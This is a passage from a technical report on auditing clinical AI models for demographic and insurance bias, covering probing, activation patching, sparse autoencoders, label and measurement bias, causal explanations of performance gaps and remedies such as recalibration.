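| Pleural effusion, original X-rays | 3.1 years | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Pleural effusion, data made more biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Pleural effusion, balanced data | about 0 | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Acne, skin images | 18.6 years | −0.18 (p = 0.07) |

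A larger age error means the encoder has kept less information about age, so a negative correlation means that models whose encoders kept less of this information were fairer. When the team changed the data, the test correctly detected a strong shortcut in the biased data and none in the balanced data.

The amount of age information a model encoded was, by itself, a poor guide to how much its performance varied with age. Among models whose age probe was off by 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when the training data were balanced and 47% when they were biased.

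Brown and colleagues count the use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Age is a real risk factor for many diseases, so a model's use of it can be justified. For acne, they found no shortcut, even though the model encoded age strongly and missed more cases in older patients. That conclusion is open to doubt, because the correlation for acne is almost as large as the one they accepted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

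They also tested whether a model that detects an enlarged heart in CheXpert images relies on race. Error rates tended to differ more between Black and white patients in versions of the model where a probe could predict race more accurately, with a correlation of 0.47. Some versions with less racial information were fairer and detected the condition equally well. This is stronger evidence that a model uses race than Glocker and colleagues found in the same collection, though they studied a different condition.

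Shortcut testing has two main weaknesses. First, it is done on a family of newly trained models, so the results describe a way of training rather than the particular model a hospital has bought. Second, discouraging an encoder from keeping racial information may also remove information about anything correlated with race, such as the type of X-ray machine.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, changed the embeddings instead of retraining the encoder. They removed the sex, race and age information that a linear classifier could extract from CheXpert embeddings, then trained new disease classifiers on the altered embeddings. With BiomedCLIP embeddings, patients under 40 had a higher underdiagnosis rate than the largest age group, and the gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. With RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, the gap fell only from 13.6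 to 10.1 points.

The gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. With RAD-DINO, the gap barely changed. These results don't rule out that the models use race, because the removal was incomplete. A small neural network could still predict race from the altered RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUROC of 0.67, and sex with an AUROC of 0.994.

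### Changing only the attribute in the input

If a model receives insurance as an input, as the readmission model of Najafi and colleagues does, an evaluator can change "Medicaid" to "private" in each record and leave everything else the same. Any change in the prediction is then caused by that field. The change may be small even if information about insurance matters to the prediction, because the model may get much the same information from the patient's diagnoses or pattern of visits. Some altered records will also be unrealistic, such as one for a 75-year-old without Medicare.

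In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used this method on two small open language models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took summaries of real hospital stays, described each patient as African-American or white, and asked the models whether the notes suggested a particular condition. They also used written scenarios in which every patient should receive pain relief. The correct answer depended on the patient's history, so race should have made no difference.

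Describing the patient as Black made a statistically significant difference in all five tests. It raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.15 for cocaine abuse and 0.18 for gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy) in the smaller model, and by 0.51 for uterine fibroids in the larger one. An increase of 0.51 would turn a 20% probability of "yes" into 29%. The smaller model became more likely to recommend pain relief for Black patients, while the larger one became less likely to.

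These results show that the models use race when it is stated explicitly. Only 4.3% of the hospital discharge summaries that Ahsan and Wallace studied mentioned race, so a test of explicit labels covers an uncommon situation. The models may respond differently to the indirect traces of race in ordinary notes. The method is also hard to apply to X-rays, which have no insurance field to change.

### Changing activations inside the model

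Activation patching can test whether a model uses information that has no input field of its own. Activations are the numbers a network's layers compute for an input. The evaluator copies some of them from one run of the model into another and observes how the output changes.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, applied this to OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model. They asked it to invent patients with various diseases. It made 94% of the patients with multiple sclerosis female, compared with about 76% in reality. To find where the model encodes gender, they followed three steps:

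1. Run the sentence "The patient is Male" and save the activations for the last word at one layer.
2. Run the request for a patient, and overwrite the activations for one piece of text at the same layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and measure the probability $p_*$ that the model writes "Male".

If $p$ is the probability without patching, the rewrite score is

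$$\frac{p_* - p}{1 - p}$$

The score is the share of the possible increase in probability that patching achieves. For example, raising the probability from 2% to 51% gives a score of 0.5.

Gender was highly localised. Patching had the largest effect in a middle layer, at the last token of the disease's name. When the team patched this layer and at least doubled the activations, every invented patient became male. Activations from the word "prostate" had the same effect, although they came from a request with no stated gender.

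Information about race was spread across more layers than information about gender. Patching an early layer or several of the middle layers had an effect, but no single layer had as strong an effect as for gender. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one.

The same study used patching to test a clinical question. It removed the gendered words from 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety, then asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered "yes" 3.5 percentage points more often with female activations than with male ones, and 8.3 points more often with Black activations than with white ones. The racial difference had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across wordings of the question. When the prompt stated the patient's gender or race instead, the differences were 3.6 and 4.3 points.

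Patching shows that activations related to race can change the model's answer. It doesn't show how much they contribute for ordinary patients, because the researchers doubled these activations and may have produced combinations that no real note would. A better test is to remove the racial information already there and see whether the answer changes. The evaluator should also make random changes of the same size for comparison, since any large enough disturbance can affect the output.

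### How a sparse autoencoder works

To remove racial information, an evaluator has to separate it from everything else in the representation, but a single entry usually reflects many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rewrite the representation as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any input. The aim is for each feature to have one recognisable meaning.

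Sainsbury and colleagues used a common type of sparse autoencoder on FlatASCEND, their health record model. It turns each representation $z$ of 384 numbers into 3,072 features, then tries to rebuild $z$ from them:

$$a = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,z + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad L = \|z - \hat z\|^2$$

TopK keeps the $K = 16$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to minimise $L$, the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt representation. Because the autoencoder can use only 16 features for each input, it has to find patterns that recur across many patients.

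Researchers then name a feature by inspecting the inputs that activate it most, so the name depends on which texts they inspect. For example, Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature with the published description "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

Each feature $i$ has its own direction $d_i$ in the representation, given by a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. To suppress the feature, the evaluator subtracts its contribution:

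$$z' = z - a_i d_i$$

If the model's last step is a weighted sum, this changes the log-odds by $-a_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$. The change depends on the angle between the disease weights and the feature, as in the two-number example. A feature perpendicular to $w$ has no effect at this step, even if it clearly indicates race.

Subtracting only the feature's contribution matters because the autoencoder rebuilds $z$ imperfectly. When Sainsbury and colleagues replaced the whole representation with the rebuilt one, the noise was about 86 times larger than with subtraction.

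### Suppressing race features in language models

Ahsan and Wallace searched for features that predict whether a hospital discharge summary describes a Black or a white patient. The best single feature reached an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.72 in the larger one. It responded to "African-American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, but also to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

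They then increased this feature's activation and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger one. Increasing the activation of features related to white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the written explanations for the altered answers mentioned race, so an evaluator could not have detected the effect by reading them.

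Suppressing the feature had a clear effect on simple tasks. When the researchers asked the smaller model to invent patients who abuse cocaine, 88% of those patients were Black. Suppression reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%.

Suppressing race-related features had little effect on realistic notes. The team suppressed seven features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, which changed the log-odds of "yes" by only 0.01% to 2.9%. The difference between Black and white versions of the same case didn't change in three of the five tests and fell slightly in the other two, such as by 0.05 from 0.51 for fibroids. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests, although it overcorrected in the cocaine abuse test.

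Changing the input had already shown that these models use race in the same tasks, so the suppression experiment missed a real effect. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be entangled with clinical concepts in complex notes, so a few features don't capture all of it. If suppressing a feature changes nothing, an evaluator can conclude only that the feature is unimportant in that task, not that the model ignores race.

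### Sparse features in health record and CT models

In FlatASCEND, the early features mostly respond to single events, such as one laboratory result, while deeper features combine many events. One deeper feature responds to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a raised white blood cell count. Another responds to three kinds of sedative that patients on ventilators often receive together.

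Sainsbury and colleagues trained the autoencoder three times from different random starting points, and only 21% of the features in a middle layer recurred in all three runs. A feature that seems to represent poverty in one run may well be missing from the next. An evaluator should therefore retrain the autoencoder before drawing conclusions from any single feature.

The sparse features also lost useful information. With data from the first 48 hours of intensive care, the original "dense" representation predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.880 in eICU, compared with 0.871 for the sparse features. The difference was much larger in MIMIC-IV, where the dense representation reached 0.914 and the sparse features 0.836, below the 0.864 from a simple count of recorded events. The sparse features did better only when the team used the entire stay, which can include events that reveal the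 outcome, such as a switch to comfort care.

The researchers suppressed features related to INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, and checked whether the model still predicted the effect of the blood thinner warfarin. In three of four experiments, this changed the prediction more than suppressing random features did on average, but the change was always within the range that random features produced. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies a different model trained on MIMIC-IV, does report measurable effects from patching selected pairs of features.

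In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to embeddings of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. They extracted 4,285 features and kept the 397 that were significantly associated with at least one later diagnosis. Some of these represented tubes, drains and traces of earlier surgery. Holland and colleagues point out that such features could confound predictions that use the whole embedding.

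Sparse features can help an evaluator test, in an audit, whether a model that seems to respond to insurance is actually responding to tubes and drains. The evaluator could check whether patients with one type of insurance have more of them, then suppress the sparse features for tubes and drains and measure how much of the effect remains.

Between 55% and 74% of the associations that *Glyph* found also appeared in its three other patient cohorts. This isn't comparable with FlatASCEND's 21%, because Holland and colleagues tested the same trained autoencoder on new patients in *Glyph*, whereas Sainsbury and colleagues retrained theirs for FlatASCEND. A feature's association with later disease also doesn't show that a particular prediction model uses it.

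### Word probabilities in ClinicalBERT

ClinicalBERT is a language model trained on notes from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston hospital data. It predicts a hidden word from the words around it. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from real notes. Soetan then compared the model's probabilities for words such as "agitated", "refused" and "agreed" with its probabilities for the same words when the sentences described white men.

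The differences were clearest for words that describe patients making decisions. The model gave "requested", "agreed" and "declined" lower probabilities for Black men and women than for white men. Soetan also concludes that most of the model's biases contradict the notes it was trained on. For example, the model gave "refused" a lower probability for Black women than for white men, but the word appeared about twice as often in notes about Black patients as in notes about white patients.

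This second conclusion is weak. The paper's main figure is that 21 of 32 significant findings contradict the notes, but its tables list only 17 significant findings, two of them with a p-value of 0.050. The word counts are also very small. All the reported frequencies for Asian patients are multiples of about 4.76 per 10,000 words, as they would be in a sample of 2,100 words. In a sample that small, a single extra word could reverse a comparison.

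The audit shows that stated race and gender affect ClinicalBERT's word predictions, but it doesn't test a clinical decision. A hospital predicting readmission would train a classifier on ClinicalBERT's representations, and that classifier might give no weight to whatever makes "agreed" less likely. An evaluator could test this by making the same changes to the notes and measuring the predicted risk of readmission instead.

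### Evidence that a model uses insurance status

The interventions described here concern age, sex or gender, and race, and none of them changed insurance. The studies that predict insurance from X-rays or their embeddings therefore don't show that a disease model uses information about insurance.

To test whether a model uses its insurance field, the evaluator changes only that field and reports how much the predictions change and how many patients cross the decision threshold.

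For an X-ray model, the evaluator first has to find the relevant direction by comparing Medicaid and privately insured patients matched on age, diagnoses and type of X-ray. Without matching, the direction may mainly represent some other difference between the groups. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging embeddings, cites research in which the model of scanner strongly predicted whether an image was labelled as a hip fracture.

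The evaluator can then shift the representations of new patients along that direction by the average difference between the groups, and compare the change in predictions with the change from shifts of the same length in random directions. If the first change is consistently larger, the evaluator can say that the model uses information associated with insurance, but not that it uses insurance status itself, because matching can't remove unrecorded differences between the groups.

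The size of the change matters as much as its statistical significance. With a decision threshold of 30%, an increase of 0.26 in the log-odds, as in the 80° example, would newly flag patients whose predicted risk had been between about 25% and 30%. If few patients fall in that range, the model could use the information without changing many decisions.

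## Finding the cause of a difference

A hospital that finds a gap in error rates too large to be chance still has to find the cause before it knows what to fix. If a model misses illness in poorer patients because their records are incomplete, adding more records that are just as incomplete won't help. Even perfect records won't fix a model that predicts the wrong outcome. Each possible cause needs a different check, and most of these checks require data that an ordinary audit doesn't include.

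### The wrong target

A model can accurately predict something other than what the hospital cares about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their medical costs for the next year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward everyone with predicted costs above the 97th percentile for this support.

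The team compared the scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so accurate cost predictions gave them lower scores than equally ill white patients.

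Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. These are the results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Target | Share who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

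Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the model then found fewer of the most expensive patients. The study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, and none of the retrained models came close to it. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill.

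The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

To detect a wrong target, an evaluator compares patients with the same score on a second outcome that is closer to the purpose of the programme. If $R$ is the score and $H$ a measure of health, the question is whether

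$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

An audit of costs alone would have found little wrong. Recorded diagnoses, like costs, depend on access to care, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. These measures, too, showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

### Incomplete records

Juhn and colleagues, whose 2022 study Razzano reviews, tested models that predict whether a child with asthma will have an attack within a year. They ranked families by the value and size of their homes, and compared the lowest quarter with everyone else. Their main measure was the balanced error rate, the average of the two kinds of error:

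$$\text{BER} = \frac{(1 - \text{sensitivity}) + \text{FPR}}{2}$$

For one model, it was 0.53 for the poorer children and 0.39 for the others, a ratio of 1.35. The poorer children's records were also less complete. In the training data, asthma severity was missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others, and smoking status for 73% of the poorer children and 38% of the others.

Incomplete records are a plausible explanation, but the evidence is weak. The test data included only 15 poorer children. Eight of them had an attack, and the model identified three. If it had identified one more, the ratio would have fallen to about 1.2. The study also didn't test whether the missing entries caused the errors.

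An evaluator could test this by deleting entries from the better-off children's records until they are as incomplete as the poorer children's. If the model then makes errors equally often for both groups, missing data could explain the gap. Filling in the missing entries in the poorer children's records, perhaps by asking their families, would be more convincing but would take longer.

Some records contain too little data for the model to produce a score. *Equity in using artificial intelligence mortality predictions* compares 10,067 hospital patients who had no score with 3,643 whose scores indicated a raised risk of death. The patients without a score were younger (median age 60, compared with 72) and more often non-White (29%, compared with 13%). This is partly because high scores go mainly to older people, but an audit that starts from the list of scores would still leave out all 10,067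 patients without one.

### Biased measurement

A pulse oximeter clips to a finger or ear lobe and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. Aoki, Barrant and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*, explain that manufacturers calibrate most reliable devices on healthy volunteers. They can lower a volunteer's oxygen only to a certain level and must extrapolate below it, which can make low readings inaccurate, especially in people with dark skin.

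An arterial blood test measures oxygen levels more accurately than a pulse oximeter does. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* compares 9,023 oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes. The oximeter missed low oxygen in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of those from white children. After adjustment for age, sex, the reading itself, and heart and blood pressure drugs, the odds of missing low oxygen were 2.16 times as high for Black children. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* cites a larger difference, 17% versus 6.2%, but notes that results are mixed.

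Pulse oximeter readings can be less consistent for Black patients, as well as too high. In *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans, recent agreement between an oximeter reading and a blood test was a less reliable sign that later readings would be accurate for Black patients than for white patients.

A model that receives these readings as input will tend to underestimate the risk for patients whose oxygen is lower than the reading. The practical effect is less clear. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* tests models that estimate the pressure of oxygen in the blood from oximeter readings. The neural network's typical error was only about 5% larger for Black patients than for white patients, although an average error can hide the few dangerous cases. The review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities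 in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* reports suggestive evidence of harm to patients, but not enough for firm conclusions.

Paired measurements reveal this kind of bias directly, but doctors order arterial blood tests mainly for patients they are worried about, so the pairs may not represent everyone. Race is also a crude stand-in for skin colour, which researchers can measure.

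### Biased labels

If doctors have overlooked a disease more often in one group, their mistakes end up in both the training and the test labels, as in the dispute over chest X-rays. This distorts calibration as well as error rates. Suppose that 20% of a group has a disease but only 15% has a diagnosis. A model that predicts an average risk of 15% will look calibrated, while one that correctly predicts 20% will seem to overestimate the risk.

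Juhn and colleagues looked for undiagnosed asthma by checking children's records against a fixed list of criteria. Among the children in the training data who met the criteria, 4 of the 34 poorer ones (12%) and 11 of the 112 others (9.8%) had no diagnosis. With so few children, that difference is too small to mean much. In their earlier work, diagnosis codes identified only 31% of children with asthma, while software that read the notes identified 81%.

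Biased measurement can also produce biased labels. If a hospital defines low oxygen by an oximeter reading, a model that predicts low oxygen will be trained and tested on readings that miss more cases in Black patients.

No statistic based on the recorded labels can reveal this problem. The evaluator needs an independent diagnosis, for example from specialists who re-examine a random sample of each group without seeing the original diagnosis or the model's score. The sample must include patients recorded as healthy, because the missed cases are among them. An outcome that doesn't depend on a doctor's suspicion, such as death, avoids the problem but may not be the outcome the hospital needs to predict.

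### Too few training examples

Training reduces the total error over all patients, so a group that makes up 5% of the data has little influence on the model. If the disease looks different in that group, the model may never learn the difference. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which performance consistently declined for whichever sex had fewer examples. *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* reports higher balanced error rates for people of lower socioeconomic status in nearly all its tests of models that predict dementia. It identifies this group's small share of the data as one important factor.

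An evaluator can test this explanation by changing the group's share of the training data and keeping everything else the same. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* reports this test for lung disease and allergy models. The researchers set aside 58 test patients, half of them poorer and half better off. They then trained models on 140 other patients, of whom 50%, 37.5%, 25% or 12.5% were poorer, and repeated this 1,000 times with different randomly chosen patients. The number of examples matters if errors for poorer patients rise as their share falls, but the problem lies elsewhere if errors stay flat.

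The same study also compared poorer and better-off patients in separate pools. It found no significant difference for asthma or allergic rhinitis, but the model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was more accurate for better-off patients. Neither group could outnumber the other in separate pools, so something else must explain that difference. Similarly, in the chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues, training encoders on equal numbers from each racial group left the gaps largely unchanged.

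### Selection into the dataset

People enter a hospital's dataset only if they go to that hospital. If poor patients come only when they are very ill, a model trained on that data learns only from their severe cases and may do badly on poor patients who are less ill. The hospital can't detect this from its own data, because the less ill patients aren't in it.

The method of Liu and colleagues puts an upper limit on the damage. As in their simpler weighting, each patient gets a weight $w$ for the characteristics that the evaluator can observe in the whole population, such as income. A second factor, $\phi$, covers characteristics $u^*$ for which only summary statistics are available, such as disability:

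$$\text{population error} \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{hospital}}\bigl[\, w \cdot \phi \cdot \ell \,\bigr], \qquad \phi = \frac{\max_{u^*} p(x, y \mid u^*, \tilde u)}{p(x, y \mid \tilde u)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's error for a patient with data $x$ and outcome $y$, $\tilde u$ is the observed characteristics, and both probabilities come from the hospital's data. Suppose patients with a certain combination of data and outcome make up 5% of the hospital's low-income patients, but 10% of those who are disabled and 4% of those who are not. Nobody knows how many low-income people in the population are disabled, so the method assumes the worst case, that all of them are. Then $\phi = 10/5 = 2$, and errors on these patients count double.

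Liu and colleagues tested the limit on 255,612 participants in All of Us by simulating hospitals that attract some people more than others. The true error stayed within the limit in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the next best method. The limit was also fairly tight, exceeding the true error by an average of 0.06 in log loss. They then treated MIMIC-IV as the hospital and All of Us as the population. For predictions of high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, where they could check the limit against the true error, the two were close.

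The method assumes that every kind of person in the population has some chance of appearing in the hospital's data, and that attendance doesn't depend on health among people with the same listed characteristics. Liu and colleagues provide tests for both assumptions, and warn that the limit can be too low when the sample is small or selection is strong. The result is an average over the population, so an evaluator concerned about Medicaid patients would have to calculate it for them separately. Even a high limit shows only that selection could cause a gap.

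### Real differences in illness

Groups may truly differ in how ill they are when they arrive. On average, the Black patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study were nearly three years younger than the white patients but had more active chronic conditions (1.9 versus 1.2). Differences in diagnosis are unlikely to explain all of this gap, because laboratory results also differed. Average HbA1c, for example, was 6.4% in Black patients and 5.9% in white patients.

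A real difference can still have social causes. The same Black patients had fewer outpatient visits per year (4.3 compared with 4.9) but almost twice as many emergency visits (0.35 compared with 0.19), which suggests that some of them got care later than they should have.

Real differences between groups can produce gaps in model performance in either direction. In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Black and low-income patients in Maryland and Florida had more false alarms, while white and better-off patients had more missed readmissions. We would expect this if Black and low-income patients really return to hospital more often. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* reports that models predicting childhood obesity did slightly better for African American children and those on Medicaid than for children overall, which surprised the researchers.

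To check for real differences, an evaluator needs a measure of severity that staff record for everyone on arrival, such as blood pressure or a routine blood test. If patients with the same severity have the same error rates in both groups, the overall gap comes from a difference in how ill the groups are. This check works only if the measure is equally accurate in both groups, which an oximeter reading may not be.

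### Another variable at work

Teeple, Chivers and colleagues (*Evaluating equity in performance*, 2023) studied a model that predicts death within six months, so that doctors can offer palliative care to patients who might benefit. They tested it on 58,464 admissions to three hospitals in one health system. The share of deaths it missed was 4.9 percentage points higher among Black patients than among white patients, and the share of survivors it wrongly flagged was 6.0 points lower. The pattern was similar for Hispanic patients, for patients with Medicaid or no recorded insurance, and for those from poorer postcodes. Neither the AUROC nor calibration differed consistently between groups.

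This looks like a downward shift in scores, and age is a likely reason. Age had the second-largest effect in the model, and the Black patients were on average about a third of a standard deviation younger than the white patients. The model gives younger patients lower scores, which is usually correct but makes it more likely to miss those who die.

Teeple and colleagues suggest that age may explain the gap between Black and white patients. A direct test would compare Black and white patients at the same hospital within narrow age bands, or weight the white patients so that their age distribution matches that of the Black patients. If the gap disappears, age is enough to explain it.

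The gap could still be unacceptable even if age explains it. If poverty and poor access to care make people seriously ill at younger ages, a model that relies heavily on age will tend to miss them, and they will be offered palliative care less often.

### Why different causes produce the same figures

A causal diagram uses arrows to show what affects what. In the simplest version for a clinical model, a patient's group affects how ill the patient is, illness affects the recorded data and the recorded outcome, and the model turns the data into a score:

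```
group ---> illness ---> recorded data ---> score
              |
              +-------> recorded outcome
```

This diagram already allows for real differences in illness. Biased measurement and incomplete records add an arrow from group to recorded data, because equally ill patients from different groups then have different data. Biased labels and wrong targets, such as cost, add an arrow from group to recorded outcome. Auditors can observe everything in the diagram except illness itself, so they often can't tell which arrows are there.

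Suppose that an audit covers 1,000 patients in each of two groups. In group A the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. In group B it flags 60 of the 100 patients recorded as ill and 90 of the 900 recorded as healthy, so sensitivity is only 60% and the false positive rate is again 10%. At least three situations fit these figures:

| Cause | What is true in group B | What extra data would show |
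|---|---|---|
| Biased measurement | 100 patients are ill, but a device makes 20 of them look healthier than they are | A more accurate test disagrees with the device more often in group B |
| Biased labels | 150 are ill, 50 of them without a diagnosis, and the model has learned to score such patients low | Specialists who re-examine 90 random patients recorded as healthy find about 5 who are ill |
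| Real difference | 100 are ill, but more of them have early disease that is hard to detect | Device and diagnoses hold up, and patients at the same stage have the same sensitivity in both groups |

In the second situation, the audit counts some correct flags as false alarms. If the model flags 30 of the 50 undiagnosed patients, a third of the 90 flags counted as false alarms are correct.

An accurate measurement of illness, even in a small sample, lets an evaluator tell whether groups differ in how ill they are, in how their data are recorded, or in how their outcomes are recorded. The evaluator compares equally ill patients and checks whether their recorded data differ by group, and then whether their recorded outcomes do. To check whether age explains the difference, the evaluator can compare patients of the same age, which takes little work because age is usually in the record already.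 A shortage of training examples affects how the model turns data into a score, and the evaluator has to retrain the model to detect it. Detecting selection requires information about people outside the dataset.

Many causal models can produce the same dataset, so the data alone generally can't identify the right one. Researchers also need experiments, expert knowledge and explicit assumptions about what they haven't observed, such as access to care. Kusner and Loftus make this general point in a 2020 article, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

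A difference can also have several causes at once, and a procedure that returns only one, like KAISEN's diagnostic, will then give a misleading answer. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* cites a systematic review that describes the main causes of such disparities as interrelated. For example, a patient who can't get an appointment may end up with a sparse medical record, a missed diagnosis and a more advanced illness.

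### Two readings of race

When race improves a model's predictions or its error rates differ by race, one interpretation is that race is a marker of social exposure, because it correlates with income, neighbourhood, discrimination and access to care, which affect health. Another is that race is a biological variable, and that bodies differ by race in ways a formula should correct for. The second interpretation once shaped ordinary medical practice. For instance, *AI bias in health care reads the writer, not the symptom* (Hauben, 2026) reports that one such correction overestimated Black patients' kidney function for twenty years.

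Better predictions after adding race don't show which of the two readings of race is correct, because we would expect them under either one. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe a study in which adding age, race, sex and insurance type improved predictions of death. A more informative test is to add the social variables themselves. Were and colleagues cite a model of death in hospital whose predictions for Black patients improved when its developers added location, income, wealth, language and education.

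Comparing neighbourhoods can also help separate social causes from biological ones. Medical Xpress (2023) reports a study led by Johns Hopkins researchers that compared spending on Black and white adults at the same level of health. Spending on Black adults was much lower in the least racially integrated neighbourhoods, but nearly the same as on white adults in the most integrated ones. A fixed biological difference would not disappear in integrated neighbourhoods. People in those neighbourhoods may differ in other ways, such as income, but that would also be a social explanation. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

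These studies concern care and spending more than disease, so they don't rule out every biological difference. Some genetic diseases are more common among people with certain ancestry, and skin pigment affects oximeter readings. But in both cases doctors can measure the relevant trait directly, and a patient's genetic test or skin tone is more informative than their race.

The evidence therefore supports treating race mainly as a marker of social exposure. Claiming that race itself has a biological effect requires identifying a specific mechanism and measuring it, which a racial difference in a model's output does not do.

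## Choosing a remedy

A remedy has to fit the cause of the difference between patient groups. Lowering the decision threshold for Medicaid patients can help if a model's scores run too low for them, but not if the model predicts costs when the hospital needs to predict illness.

| Finding | Remedy that fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The target is a poor stand-in for need | Predict an outcome closer to need | New outcome data, and worse prediction of the old target |
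| Doctors miss the disease more often in one group | Re-examine a sample, then correct or retrain the model | Specialists' time |
| Ranking is equal but scores are shifted | Recalibrate, or set separate thresholds | The hospital must know each patient's group and justify using it |
| Ranking is weaker in one group | Collect more data or better inputs | Time and money |
| The model relies on a shortcut | Rebalance the training data, or remove the information | Often worse calibration, and the benefit may not carry over to other hospitals |
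| The model is nearly useless for one group | Stop using it for them | Those patients need another form of assessment |

The target and the labels come first, because every other remedy relies on them to decide what counts as an error.

### Correcting the target and the data

Changing the target means retraining the model to predict a different outcome. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict chronic conditions instead of costs, it flagged more Black patients but fewer of the most expensive ones. Missing those expensive patients matters more if the programme exists to save money than if it exists to help the sickest people.

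Correcting biased labels requires independent diagnoses. Suppose specialists re-examine a random sample of patients and find that doctors had diagnosed only 75% of the ill patients in one group. If the doctors missed ill patients at random, someone with a 15% chance of a diagnosis has a 20% chance of the disease (15/0.75), so the hospital can divide that group's predictions by 0.75. But doctors probably miss mild or unusual cases more often. Dividing by 0.75 then corrects the group's average prediction but not how the model ranks its patients by risk, and the developers have to retrain the model on many more re-examined patients.

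When records are sparse or devices are inaccurate, the remedy is to collect better data before the model makes its prediction. A nurse can ask about missing history, or a doctor can confirm a borderline oximeter reading with a blood test. This takes staff time at every visit, but patients benefit even if nobody uses the model.

### Recalibration and separate thresholds

Recalibration adjusts a model's predictions without changing the model itself, so a hospital can use it on a model it has bought and cannot retrain. The hospital puts each prediction through the calibration regression it has already fitted for that patient's group and uses the resulting probability as the corrected prediction. For the invented group B, whose intercept was −0.6, a prediction of 30% becomes 19%. The order of patients within the group stays the same, so the group's AUROC does too.

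Recalibrating a group separately requires enough patients with the outcome. In the eICU example, 10 Hispanic patients died. An intercept estimated from 10 deaths has a 95% margin of error of at least 0.6 in either direction, as large as the correction for group B, so recalibrating such a group separately could easily make its predictions worse.

Setting a separate threshold for each group changes the decisions but not the predicted probabilities. Adjusting a group's threshold can match both its false negative and false positive rates to another group's if the scores are only shifted, as in group B, but not if the model ranks patients less accurately, as in group C. Matching group A's sensitivity in group C meant a false positive rate of 48%, compared with 26% in A.

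The hospital could still equalise both rates by making the model worse for group A, for instance by randomly flagging more of that group's healthy patients until 48% of them get false alarms. This approach, which researchers call levelling down, satisfies equalized odds but doesn't help anyone in group C.

### The objection to treating equal scores differently

With separate thresholds, one patient can get the test while another with the same score does not, because they belong to different groups. Many people find this unfair. It also carries legal risk. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health programmes that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. An explicit racial threshold could easily prompt a complaint.

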